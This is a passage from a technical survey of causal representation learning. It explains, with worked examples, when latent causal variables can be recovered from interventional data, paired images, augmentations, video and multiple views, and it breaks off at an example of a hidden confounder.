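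A second perfect intervention on z₂ solves the problem. Suppose farmers in another region give z₂ a variance of 4 instead of 1. Neither region's mechanism for z₂ involves z₁, and the mechanism for z₁ is the same in both. The log densities therefore differ by 3z₂²/8 plus a constant, and the score shifts by (0, 0.75x₂), which isolates z₂ = x₂.

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule that an intervention can change the score only in the coordinates of the variable it targets and that variable's direct causes. The scores under two sufficiently different perfect interventions on the same variable differ only in that variable's coordinate.

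The algorithm uses this rule to search for the right latent variables. The shift in latent coordinates equals Jᵀ times the shift in pixel coordinates, where J is the matrix that records how much each pixel changes when each latent variable changes. In the example, Jᵀ turns (1.5, −1.5) into (1.5, 0). With most other choices of latent variables, both entries would be non-zero. The algorithm therefore searches among models that reconstruct the images perfectly for the one whose latent shifts contain the most zeros. An earlier version of the method, in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023), covered only linear mixing.

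### One perfect intervention per variable is enough for linear mixing

If the mixing is linear, as in the two-pixel example, the second intervention on z₂ is unnecessary. The change in rainfall already identifies z₁, so the other learned variable must be z₂ + c·z₁ for some number c, up to scale. In the region where farmers control the grass, z₁ and z₂ are independent, so the covariance of z₁ with z₂ + c·z₁ is c times the variance of z₁. A perfect intervention requires the two learned variables to be independent there, so c must be 0.

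Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with observational data, is enough when both the mixing and the latent equations are linear. Their method also works out which dataset belongs to which variable. In the example, minus twice the log density is, apart from constants:

- in ordinary conditions, (x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂ − x₁)²
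- with unusual rainfall, ¼(x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂ − x₁)²
- with farmers' control of the grass, (x₁ − x₂)² + x₂²

The rainfall changes only one square, so the difference from ordinary conditions is a multiple of (x₁ − x₂)². The farmers replace one square with another, so the difference involves two squares. Squires and colleagues express this as the rank of the difference between two precision matrices (inverse covariance matrices). The rank is 1 if the targeted variable has no causes and 2 if it has some. The method first finds a dataset whose difference has rank 1, then removes the direction this reveals and repeats the test on what remains, working from causes to effects. Similar rank tests show how many latent variables there are and which dataset is observational.

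Every latent variable may need its own intervention. Suppose the researcher has only the ordinary photographs and those from the years with unusual rainfall. The noise e₂ = z₂ − z₁ is independent of z₁ and has the same distribution in both sets. Both sets are therefore fitted perfectly by a model in which z₁ and e₂ are the latent variables, no arrow connects them, and the pixels are x₁ = 2z₁ + e₂ and x₂ = z₁ + e₂. Squires and colleagues show that, for any number of latent variables, if even one has no intervention, the true model can be indistinguishable from others.

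This describes the worst case. If the only intervention is on the greenness, the difference has rank 2, so the greenness must have a cause. Squires and colleagues found in preliminary computations that the coefficients still seem undetermined.

Varici and colleagues extend the positive result to latent variables with arbitrary nonlinear equations, as long as the mixing is linear. They assume that an intervention changes the score's coordinate for the target variable differently from its coordinate for each of the target's direct causes. Perfect interventions always have this property if each latent variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

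### What soft interventions leave mixed

Suppose that irrigation halves the influence of the climate without removing it, so that z₂ := 0.5z₁ + e₂. The variable w = z₂ − 0.5z₁ then equals 0.5z₁ + e₂ in ordinary conditions and e₂ alone with irrigation. A researcher can therefore explain all the data equally well by taking w as the second latent variable and the intervention as perfect, or by taking z₂ as that variable and the intervention as soft.

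In a linear Gaussian model, soft interventions recover each hidden variable only up to mixing with its direct and indirect causes. They also reveal which variables cause which others, but not whether each cause is direct or indirect. Squires and colleagues prove that soft interventions can't recover more than this in linear models. Varici and colleagues prove that one soft intervention per variable is enough to recover this much for any model of the hidden variables, as long as the images are a linear function of them.

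The example also shows the danger of assuming that an intervention was perfect. The test for zero covariance would select w, and the result would look as convincing as a correct one. The researcher would have to know something about the farmers to rule w out.

Some soft interventions reveal even less. Suppose fertiliser raises the greenness by one unit everywhere, so that z₂ := z₁ + e₂ + 1. The log density then changes by z₂ − z₁ − ½, which depends only on the noise e₂ = z₂ − z₁, so the comparison isolates the noise instead of the greenness. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) proves that such pure shifts are not enough for identification in linear models. The general reason, given in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues,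 2023), is that if interventions change only the noise, a model whose latent variables are the independent noise terms fits every dataset as well as the true model does.

Nonlinear latent equations can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the climate affects the ground, and the ground alone affects how many animals graze there. If a researcher replaced the ground g with g + c, where c is the climate, the number of animals would depend on both g + c and c. An intervention on the animals would then shift the score in the climate coordinate too. Varici and colleagues show that, with linear mixing and sufficiently nonlinear equations, one soft intervention per variable is enough to rule out such replacements and recover the whole causal graph. A variable may still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In this example, the ground can be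 recovered without any climate mixed in, because the climate does not directly affect the animals. The number of animals has no effects of its own, so it may still be mixed with the ground.

### Density ratios for an unknown mixing function

A real camera does not add latent variables together, so the argument has to work for other mixing functions. Let the image be x = f(z), where f is any smooth function with a smooth inverse. The density of an image is then

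p(x) = p₁(z₁) p₂(z₂ | z₁) |det J(x)|

where J is now the Jacobian of the inverse of f, which the researcher does not know.

Now take two regions, a and b, whose farmers perfectly control the grass in different ways, and divide one density by the other:

pᵃ(x) / pᵇ(x) = [p₁(z₁) qᵃ(z₂) |det J(x)|] / [p₁(z₁) qᵇ(z₂) |det J(x)|] = qᵃ(z₂) / qᵇ(z₂)

The unknown Jacobian cancels because both regions have the same mixing function. The mechanism of z₁ also cancels, so the remaining ratio depends only on z₂. If the photographers in region b used a different camera, the Jacobian would not cancel and this argument would fail.

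The ratio can be easy to estimate. Suppose z₂ is normal with variance 1 in both regions, with mean 1 in region a and mean 0 in region b. The logarithm of the ratio is then z₂ − ½. If a classifier learns to tell which region a photograph comes from, using equal numbers of photographs from each, its ideal log-odds are also z₂ − ½. An ordinary predictor of the region would therefore recover the greenness of the ground from the pixels without any greenness labels.

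To show that any other explanation of the data must agree, let ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ be the latent variables of another model that fits both regions and treats both interventions as acting on ẑ₂. Its ratio depends only on ẑ₂ and must equal the true ratio R(z₂) for every image. Differentiating with respect to ẑ₁ gives

0 = R′(z₂) · ∂z₂/∂ẑ₁

If R′ is never zero, z₂ cannot depend on ẑ₁, so the two models' versions of greenness differ only by rescaling or bending. The condition on R′ requires the two interventions to differ in the right way over the whole range of values. If they had identical effects for more than one variable over some range, a model could mix those variables there without changing the distribution of the images.

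von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this for any number of latent variables, with no restriction on the form of their equations. The theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable, but no observational data. It also requires the true number of latent variables and an assumption called faithfulness, which excludes models where causal influences happen to cancel exactly.

The researcher needs to know which two datasets share a target, but not what that target is. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this amounts to knowing the targets. Once the datasets are paired, only the name of each pair's variable is missing, and the names are arbitrary. Varici and colleagues' theorem for general mixing needs two perfect interventions per variable and an observational dataset, but it doesn't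 require knowing which datasets share a target or assuming faithfulness.

### Can one intervention per variable be enough here too?

Two latent variables can be recovered under an extra condition. Comparing ordinary photographs with those from the years with unusual rainfall gives the ratio p̃₁(z₁)/p₁(z₁), which identifies z₁. For z₂, von Kügelgen and colleagues use independence, as in the linear case. When farmers perfectly control the grass, z₁ and z₂ are independent, and so are the learned variables ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. The function that converts ẑ₂ to z₂ must then turn the same distribution of ẑ₂ into the same distribution of z₂ at every value of ẑ₁. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can do this, and a smooth model cannot jump between them as ẑ₁ changes, so the function is the same for every ẑ₁.

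This argument relies on the learned model attributing each dataset to the right variable. A model that swapped the targets might also fit the data, though only by coincidence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude such coincidences with a condition on p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁), the ratio between the new and old mechanisms of z₂. The average of this ratio is 1 both in ordinary conditions and after a change in the mechanism of z₁. The condition requires the average of some continuous function of the ratio, such as its square, to differ between these two settings. They argue that randomly chosen mechanisms should satisfy it.

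One perfect intervention per variable is conjectured to be enough to recover the hidden variables in models with more than two variables as well. This is hard to prove because a proof must rule out every wrong assignment of datasets to intervention targets. There are n! − 1 wrong assignments for n variables, which is 1 for two variables and 119 for five.

Restricting the latent equations avoids the problem. Buchholz and colleagues allow any smooth invertible mixing but assume that the latent variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise. According to the comparison by Varici and colleagues, one perfect intervention per variable then gives full recovery, while one soft intervention per variable gives recovery up to mixing with ancestors. Squires and colleagues obtained the same levels of recovery for linear mixing. Assuming linear equations rules out many ordinary relations, such as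 grass growing best in moderately wet places.

### Using the range of values instead of densities

Another approach restricts the mixing function but hardly restricts the latent variables. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assume that each pixel is a polynomial function of the latent variables. They first show that if a model with a polynomial decoder reconstructs the images perfectly, it recovers a linear mixture of the latent variables, up to a shift. For example, with a single latent variable z and pixels that are quadratic in z, the learned variable ẑ and its square can both be at most quadratic in z. If ẑ were quadratic, its square would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear in z.

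Interventions that hold a variable at a constant value then undo the mixing. In the two-pixel example, suppose that every photograph in one dataset has a greenness of exactly 1. The pixels are then z₁ + 1 and 1. The only combinations of pixels that do not vary are multiples of x₂, so x₂ must be the variable the intervention fixed. One such intervention per variable recovers all of them up to order, shift and scale, provided the other variables can vary in every direction while one is fixed. The argument depends only on the values the variables can take, so it needs no assumption about their densities or causal graph.

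Ahuja and colleagues also treat weaker interventions that produce independent support, the condition in Wang's result. In their example, one ball's position in a box limits where a second ball can be. A soft intervention may weaken this influence enough for the second ball to appear anywhere in the box, even though their positions are still correlated. The learned variables must then have independent support too, which separates them into blocks. If the target's range becomes independent of the range of every other latent variable, the method can isolate a single variable.

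In Ahuja and colleagues' simulations with polynomial mixing, one fixed-value intervention per variable raised the average correlation between the learned and true variables from 0.60–0.80 to 0.95–1. The result may hold more widely than the theorem guarantees. With ten latent variables and cubic polynomials, the theorem requires at least 286 observed numbers, but the simulation reached correlations of 0.97 or higher with only 200.

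The polynomial assumption matters more for images. On computer-generated images of two balls, fixing each of the four coordinates at one value gave correlations of only 0.33 to 0.43. Five values per coordinate gave 0.77 to 0.88, and nine gave 0.81 to 0.88. This agrees with another of the paper's theorems, in which a general mixing function requires many fixed values per variable and recovery is only approximate. Using nine values for each coordinate requires 36 interventional datasets, even for a scene with two balls.

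### Environments that nobody designed

Many theorems assume perfect interventions on one variable at a time, but photographs from different countries rarely differ in this way. Ng and colleagues therefore argue that a realistic result should allow soft interventions, work without knowing which variables are targeted or which datasets share a target, and allow several mechanisms to change at once. They prove such a result for any smooth invertible mixing, provided that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The method recovers the whole causal graph, and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents.

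Earlier work used the second derivatives of the log density to find which latent variables are directly dependent given all the others. These derivatives are symmetric, so they cannot determine the direction of every arrow. Ng and colleagues add third derivatives, which are zero in the coordinate of a variable that has no effects. Welch and colleagues used the same asymmetry for a single dataset with linear mixing. Ng and colleagues use changes between environments to make up for not knowing the mixing function.

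This requires many environments. Every derivative that can be non-zero counts as an unknown, and the environments must change these unknowns in linearly independent ways. If climate causes both the animal and the ground, there are 11 unknowns, so 12 environments are needed. Ten latent variables that are all connected to one another require at least 240 environments.

The table summarises the main theorems. "Any" mixing means any smooth function with a smooth inverse, and "rescaling" includes nonlinear rescaling when the mixing is neither linear nor polynomial.

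| Theorem | Mixing | Latent model | Interventions | Recovery up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Relabelling and rescaling |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per variable | Mixing with ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One perfect per variable | Relabelling and rescaling |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft per variable | Mixing with surrounding parents |
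| Buchholz and colleagues | Any | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per variable | Relabelling and rescaling |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One fixed value per variable | Relabelling, shift and rescaling |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Bounded | Perfect, or soft with independent support | Blocks |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any, two variables | One perfect per variable | Relabelling and rescaling |
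| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any | Two perfect per variable, pairs known | Relabelling and rescaling |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Any | Two perfect per variable, pairs unknown | Relabelling and rescaling |
| Ng and colleagues | Any | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Many environments, soft, several targets | Mixing with surrounding parents |

### What the recovered variables can be used for

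Even at the finest grade, researchers do not learn the units of a latent variable, so they cannot say how many degrees or millimetres an intervention would add. von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the strength of each causal arrow is still meaningful. They measure it by cutting the arrow, replacing the cause's input to the effect with an independent copy, and calculating how much the joint distribution changes. In the two-pixel example with ordinary conditions, the influence of wetness on greenness is half a bit, even if the method returns the cube of the wetness instead of the wetness itself. A researcher could therefore compare the strength of an arrow in two countries without knowing the scale of either variable.

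For some predictions it is unnecessary to recover the latent variables at all. Suppose the researcher has ordinary photographs with density p, photographs after a change in rainfall with density pʳ, and photographs after a change in farming with density pᶠ. If both changes happened together, modularity implies that the density would be

pʳ(x) pᶠ(x) / p(x)

The unchanged mechanisms and one copy of the Jacobian cancel, leaving both new mechanisms and the original mixing. Varici and colleagues write this relation in terms of scores and use it to predict unseen combinations of interventions directly from the pixels.

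### Fewer environments and limited samples

A scene with 100 latent variables would require 100 interventional datasets under most of the theorems for linear mixing, and 200 under the general ones. Changing several variables at once can reduce this number. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that with linear mixing and linear latent equations, the number of datasets need only grow with the logarithm of the number of variables.

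In their model, an intervention fixes its targets at constant values, so those variables no longer contribute to the variation between images. If wetness is constant in the two-pixel example, the images vary only along (1, 1), the direction in which greenness changes the pixels. With more variables, several directions remain, and the method looks for those that different datasets share.

Four datasets can identify six variables if each variable varies in a different pair of datasets and is constant in the other two. Any direction of variation that two datasets share must come from the one variable that varies in both. Thirteen datasets are enough for 1,000 variables. The researcher does not have to know which variables each dataset holds constant, and can infer this from the number of directions that each combination of datasets shares. But for any two variables, there must be a dataset that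 holds the first constant and not the second, and another that does the reverse.

To find the causal graph, Lee and colleagues also need observational data at two noise levels. Suppose z₂ := z₁ + e₂ at both levels, while the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of e₂ stays at 1. The best linear prediction of z₂ from z₁ has coefficient 1 at both levels, but the coefficient for predicting z₁ from z₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which shows that the arrow runs from z₁ to z₂. The theorem requires the noise of each variable to change by a different factor.

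All the theorems in the table assume that the researcher knows the exact distribution of images in each environment. Finite samples can make a large difference. Squires and colleagues simulated five latent variables and ten observed ones, with sample sizes from 2,500 to 250,000, and found that errors shrank as samples grew. They then ran a second simulation, with parameters taken from measurements of gene activity in about 90,000 lung cancer cells. The interventions were mutations of a cancer gene and had weaker effects than those in the first simulation. The second simulation used sample sizes from one million to 100 million, far more than the number of real cells.

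Lee and colleagues give explicit bounds. Let d be the number of latent variables, p the number of pixels, n the total number of images, and r the largest number of variables that vary in any one interventional dataset. With high probability, the average error in the estimated mixing function is at most a constant times

√(r log(pn) / n)

Apart from the logarithm, using 100 times as many images reduces this error by a factor of ten. Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier error bound for this kind of problem. It decreases as n^(−1/4), so the same increase in data would reduce it by a factor of about three. That result uses single-variable interventions, so it needs at least as many datasets as there are variables.

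Finding the graph takes more data. The method reliably recovers every arrow if the smallest non-zero coefficient in the latent equations exceeds a constant times

√(d² log(pn) / n)

With ten latent variables, 10,000 pixels and a million images, the square root is about 0.05. The constant is unknown and could be much larger than 1. Adding pixels hardly affects the bound, because the number of pixels, p, appears only inside the logarithm, but doubling the number of latent variables requires about four times as many images to keep the bound the same.

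The constant also grows when two latent variables, such as an animal's size and its nearness to the camera, change the pixels in nearly the same way. Both error bounds assume linear mixing and no noise in the pixels. In the method of Lee and colleagues, even a little camera noise would make the images vary in every direction, including those in which an intervention was supposed to remove the variation.

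## What do paired images, video and multiple views add?

Unpaired datasets show only how an intervention changes the distribution of images. A researcher who also knows that two images show the same scene can compare them more directly, because any latent variable that did not change has the same value in both.

Suppose an image depends on an object's position, its colour and the lighting, which are independent and standard normal. Each pair consists of an image and a second version in which one of these factors, chosen at random, has been redrawn from the same distribution. These pairs determine all three factors. Without the pairing, comparing the first images with the second reveals nothing, because both sets have the same distribution.

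If (p, c, l) goes from (1, 0.5, −1) to (1, −0.5, −1) between two paired images, only the colour changes. A rival model could use p + c and p − c as latent variables and fit either set of images on its own. But its variables would go from (1.5, 0.5, −1) to (0.5, 1.5, −1), so two of them would change. If we know that only one factor changes per pair, we can reject this model. More generally, a learned variable that stays fixed when the position changes cannot depend on the position. If it also stays fixed when the lighting changes, it can depend only on the colour.

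### Pairs that share some factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this argument for independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible mixing function. The learner must know how many factors change in each pair, but not which ones. The method recovers every factor up to relabelling and rescaling.

The theorem also requires that, for every factor, there are two kinds of pair that have only that unchanged factor in common. In the example, colour is the only factor that stays the same both in pairs with a new position and in pairs with a new lighting. With ten factors, this condition can hold only if at least five of them change in each pair. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, because the method worked better in experiments when fewer factors changed.

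The number of changes is usually unknown, so the researchers' algorithm estimates it. The algorithm uses a variational autoencoder and measures the distance between the two images' distributions for each learned variable. It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distances. If a variable's distance is below the threshold, the algorithm treats the variable as unchanged and replaces its two distributions with an average. The network must then reconstruct both images using the same value for each unchanged variable.

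Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five datasets, one of which consisted of real photographs of a robot arm. These models separated the factors better than 9,000 models trained on single images. The researchers could also choose good models without labels by checking how well each one reconstructed the pairs, a method that had not worked for single images. They then trained classifiers on the learned features with one factor held constant, for example using only red objects, and tested them on other values of that factor. The classifiers were less accurate than on familiar data but much more accurate than guessing.

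Extra information about the pairs can be harmful if it is incomplete. Labeling which factor had changed generally helped a related method when only that factor had changed. When other factors had changed too, the method did worse because it treated them as fixed.

Some cameras produce suitable pairs without extra work. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) gives the example of a stereo system, whose two images differ in viewpoint. Nearby frames from a video of a robot arm share the angles of the joints that did not move. However, Locatello and colleagues built all their pairs from known factor values, even for the real photographs.

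Ordinary image collections are less helpful. A researcher can't rely on two pictures of different cows in different countries to share any particular latent value. Successive frames from a camera trap show the same scene, but the species and the site both stay the same within each pair. Such pairs can separate the animal's pose from its surroundings, but not its species from the site. Separating species from site would take pictures of the same animal in different places.

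### What augmentation keeps and discards

Most photographs don't come in pairs, so engineers create pairs by augmentation. Contrastive learning, a common way to train networks without labels, uses two randomly altered copies of each image. An encoder learns to produce similar outputs for copies of the same image and dissimilar outputs for copies of different images.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the latent variables into content c, which augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change:

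x = f(c, s),  x̃ = f(c, s̃)

They interpret x̃ as a counterfactual image, meaning the picture that the same scene would have produced if only its style had been different. Content may influence style in their model, but style may not influence content. The encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are, and every output lies between 0 and 1. An encoder that used style would give the two copies different outputs and increase the first term. An encoder that ignored everything would reduce the first term to zero, but its outputs would have no spread. The best solution is to keep all of the content and none of the style.

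The theorem assumes a smooth, invertible mixing function, a known number of content variables, and augmentations that can vary each style variable. It allows any dependence among the latent variables, but it guarantees recovery of the content only as a block. For example, if augmentation changes neither an animal's species nor its size, the two can remain mixed in the output.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned features explained at least 98% of the variation in content. They explained only 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. The style score can't always be low, because content itself can predict style.

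The researchers then tested common augmentations on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, including cows, horses and hares. The table shows how well a simple model could predict each property from the learned features, with 1 as a perfect score. Random guessing would get the class right 14% of the time.

| How the two views differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
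|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Scene rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

None of these changes alters an object's class, so the class should be content in every row. Yet with crops alone, the features preserved the background's hue perfectly and mostly lost the class. Two crops of a cow on grass are both green, and matching them by colour is easier than recognising a cow. Adding colour distortion prevented the network from matching crops this way, and it learned the class.

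The last row shows that the theory works better when somebody changes the latent variables directly and re-renders the scene. Edits to pixels are less precise because rotating an image changes the object's position as well as its orientation, and distorting the colours produces combinations that no scene in the dataset could have. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the network can treat features of these unfamiliar images as content and use them instead of the class.

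The choice of augmentation therefore determines which features the encoder keeps, whatever their causal role. Suppose a dermatologist calls a skin mark suspicious partly because it is red. Colour distortion makes redness a style variable, so successful training removes information about redness from the features, except what the remaining content predicts. A classifier trained on those features cannot recover the removed information. Similarly, a half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so an encoder trained to ignore half-turns cannot reliably tell the two digits apart.

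von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging for this reason. The question Castro and colleagues ask about annotations is useful here too: would the annotator have given the edited image a different label? If so, the augmentation has changed a causal feature of that label. Avoiding such edits does not remove spurious features, however. An augmentation that never changes the grass leaves it in the content along with the cow.

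### Before and after an unknown intervention

Locatello and colleagues assume that the factors are independent, so a change in one never causes a change in another. Brehmer and colleagues drop this assumption. In their setting, each pair shows a system before and after an intervention on one unknown variable, while the noise in every other mechanism stays the same.

In the earlier example, wetness is z₁ and greenness is z₂ := z₁ + e₂. If wetness is 1 and e₂ is 0.5, greenness is 1.5. An intervention that raises wetness to 2 also raises greenness to 2.5. An intervention that sets greenness to 0 leaves wetness at 1.

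The noise terms are easier to compare. They are (1, 0.5) before either intervention and (2, 0.5) after the change in wetness. Under the original mechanism, a greenness of 0 with a wetness of 1 would have required e₂ = −1, so the second intervention corresponds to (1, −1). In both cases, exactly one number changes, and its position shows which variable the intervention targeted.

Perfect interventions rule out the possibility that the noise terms are the true latent variables, with no arrow between them. If somebody draws the new greenness at random without regard to the climate, it is independent of everything in the first image. The corresponding noise value still depends on the first image, because it is the new greenness minus the wetness.

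The theorem covers any acyclic causal graph with real-valued variables. It requires a smooth, invertible mixing function and interventions that are random, perfect and aimed at one variable at a time. Every variable must be the target in some pairs. The data then determine the causal graph, and every variable up to relabelling and rescaling.

Paired images make it possible to work out which intervention acted on which variable, which is difficult with unpaired data. With n latent variables, 2n numbers describe a pair of images. For a given intervention target, only n + 1 of those numbers are free, the n original values and the target's new value. Pairs with different targets therefore lie on different surfaces, and any two models that fit the data must match these surfaces one to one.

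Brehmer and colleagues say the assumption of perfect interventions is arguably the biggest mismatch with real systems. With imperfect interventions, z₂ could stay mixed with its cause z₁, as in unpaired data. Their proof also fails for angles, such as an object's rotation. Adding any other angle in the scene to a uniformly random new angle gives another uniformly random angle, so the pairs cannot rule out a model that uses the sum.

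Brehmer and colleagues tested the method on rendered objects under coloured lights and on a simulated robot arm that presses light switches. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the variables, it scored 0.99 and 0.97, compared with 0.82 and 0.34 for a version that assumed the variables were independent. It also found the correct causal graph both times. Attempts to learn an explicit graph together with the variables had often stalled at a wrong graph, so the researchers represented the graph indirectly, through a network that converts noise terms into causal variables.

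These successes involved few variables. In simulations, the method was reliable up to about ten variables, and it struggled when the lights could only be on or off. The researchers call the setting far from practical. A recording of somebody operating a machine may come close to it, but two photographs of a field before and after irrigation usually also differ in weather and season, so the noise terms that should stay fixed change too.

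### Video with known or inferred interventions

In a video, everything may change a little from one frame to the next, so *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) allows the noise to change too. It assumes that each frame has a label identifying which variables were intervened on, but not the values they were given. The interventions may be soft.

CITRIS sorts its learned variables into one block per causal variable, plus a block for everything else. It models the next frame as

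p(zᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵗ⁺¹) = Πᵢ p(zᵢᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵢᵗ⁺¹)

where zᵢ is a block and Iᵢ is 1 if there was an intervention on the corresponding variable. The past can influence every block, but each block may respond to only one intervention label. The block for everything else has no label. If the model put part of a lamp's position into the block for an object's colour, that block would also respond to interventions on the lamp, and the model would fit the video less well.

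Lippe and colleagues prove that this separates the variables if no intervention label is fully determined by another. It may be impossible to separate two variables that people always change together or never change. For example, if a ball's horizontal and vertical positions are Gaussian with constant variances, any pair of perpendicular axes can describe its movement equally well.

CITRIS recovers only the part of a variable that an intervention affects. For example, a ball might move freely inside one of two boxes, and an intervention might transfer it to the same place in the other box. CITRIS can learn which box contains the ball as the causal variable. It assigns the ball's position inside the box to the block for everything else, because the intervention never changes that position.

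One version of CITRIS first trains an ordinary autoencoder and then separates the causal variables in a second stage, so only the second stage needs interventions. On rendered video with seven causal variables and seven object shapes, each learned block explained on average 98% of the variation in its own variable and little of the variation in any other. An adapted identifiable variational autoencoder, which also received the intervention labels and the previous frame, explained 80%. After learning the separation from five shapes, CITRIS still explained 94% for two new ones.

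CITRIS assumes that causes act only from one frame to the next. A ball that hits a paddle and bounces within a single frame violates this assumption. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), CITRIS cannot find the causal graph in such cases, and its successor iCITRIS can, but only with perfect interventions. CITRIS also failed on a simple physical system in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

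The intervention labels are a larger obstacle for ordinary video. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) points out that annotating every frame is expensive, even though video itself is cheap, and that current theory often requires interventions that isolate one variable at a time.

*BISCUIT* (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) replaces the labels with a record of what an agent did, such as the movements of a robot arm. It assumes that each causal variable has two mechanisms, one when the agent interacts with it and one when the agent does not. A collision, for example, switches an object from lying still to moving. The model infers these yes-or-no interactions from the agent's actions and the frames.

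The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* mainly assumes that every variable has its own pattern of interactions and that its mechanism changes enough during an interaction or over time. The agent can affect several variables at once. Because a few yes-or-no interactions can form many patterns, a small number of different actions can be enough. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives the minimum for n variables as ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2, which is 5 actions for 8 variables and 11 for 1,000.

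BISCUIT accurately identified the causal variables in three datasets modelled on robotics. Suitable data exist for robots and computer games, which routinely record actions. Wildlife footage shows animals acting on their surroundings but has no separate record of their actions.

### Views that each show part of the scene

Different instruments can also record the same scene at the same time. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test. Each shows only some aspects of the patient's health.

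Suppose the X-ray depends on a fracture and bone density, the MRI on the fracture and swelling, and the blood test on the swelling and an infection. The X-ray and the MRI share only the fracture, so encoders that give both the same output, while varying that output as much as possible across patients, must extract the fracture. Matching the MRI with the blood test recovers the swelling in the same way. Bone density and infection each affect only one view, so matching cannot recover them directly.

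Yao and colleagues prove that the latent variables shared by any group of views are identifiable as a block. Their result allows the latent variables to cause one another and requires no interventions. But it assumes that each view determines the values of all the latent variables it depends on. An X-ray too blurred to show bone density precisely would violate this assumption.

Combining groups of views divides the latent variables into smaller blocks. The paper's main example has six latent variables and four views, each missing a different one of variables 3 to 6. Every view contains variables 1 and 2, so these two can never be separated from each other. Any three views also share one more variable, which can be separated from 1 and 2 only if it is independent of them.

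Four views form 11 groups of two or more, and training separate encoders for every group would take a lot of computation. The method therefore trains one encoder per view and learns which of the encoders' outputs each group shares. It can also estimate the number of shared variables by making the shared part as large as possible.

Hospital records and collections of captioned photographs contain such views. A photograph and the caption "cow" share information about the animal but not about the exact lighting. If captions often say "cow in a meadow", however, they also share information about the background with the photographs, and the matched features will include it.

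### Matching whatever stays the same

Yao, Rancati and colleagues argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that most of these methods do essentially the same thing. Each starts with images known to share a property of their latent variables and trains encoders to preserve it. For augmented copies, the property is the value of the content. For unpaired datasets, it may be the distribution of variables that an intervention did not affect, and for invariant prediction, a predictor's error across environments.

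The main theorem of Yao and colleagues requires the learned features to show the known invariance and to keep all the information about the variables it applies to. The invariance must also be informative, meaning it would break if the features included any other latent variable. The method then recovers each invariant group of variables as a block. They show that 30 earlier results are special cases. Variables outside these blocks are generally not identifiable, unless they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder loses no information.

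Yao and colleagues distinguish finding variables from finding the causal relations between them. Suppose rain affects grass, and grass affects the number of cows. The researchers simulate a change that replaces the greenness of the grass with random values while the number of cows still follows the old greenness. A real intervention on the grass would also change the number of cows. But the simulated change leaves the distributions of rain and cows intact, and they conclude that methods designed for interventions need only this kind of invariance to find the variables. Recovering a variable is therefore not evidence of what it causes, and finding the causal relations requires further causal assumptions.

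The same idea helped in a study of real video. Researchers filmed groups of three ants and exposed some of them to a chemical to learn how it affected grooming. A classifier had to recognise grooming in frames that nobody had labelled. Yao and colleagues treated different videos as environments and added the V-REx penalty, which discourages unequal errors between them. With ordinary training, the bias in the estimated effect was about as large as the effect itself. With a penalty weight of 100, the bias fell to 20% of the effect on average over 20 runs. Much larger weights made the classifier less accurate, so the weight had to be tuned, and a small set of labelled frames was a reasonable though imperfect guide.

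## What if there are hidden confounders or mechanisms that change together?

Most theorems about causal relations among latent variables assume that no hidden variable influences two of them. They also assume modularity, meaning that a change in one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Both assumptions can fail in ordinary image collections, because farms, hospitals and cameras differ in many ways at once.

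### A common cause that looks like an arrow

Suppose that photographs of farms depend on the greenness g of the pasture and the weight w of the cows. The farmer's budget b pays for both fertiliser and feed, but it does not appear in the picture:

- g := 0.894b + 0.447e₁
- w := 0.894b + 0.447e₂

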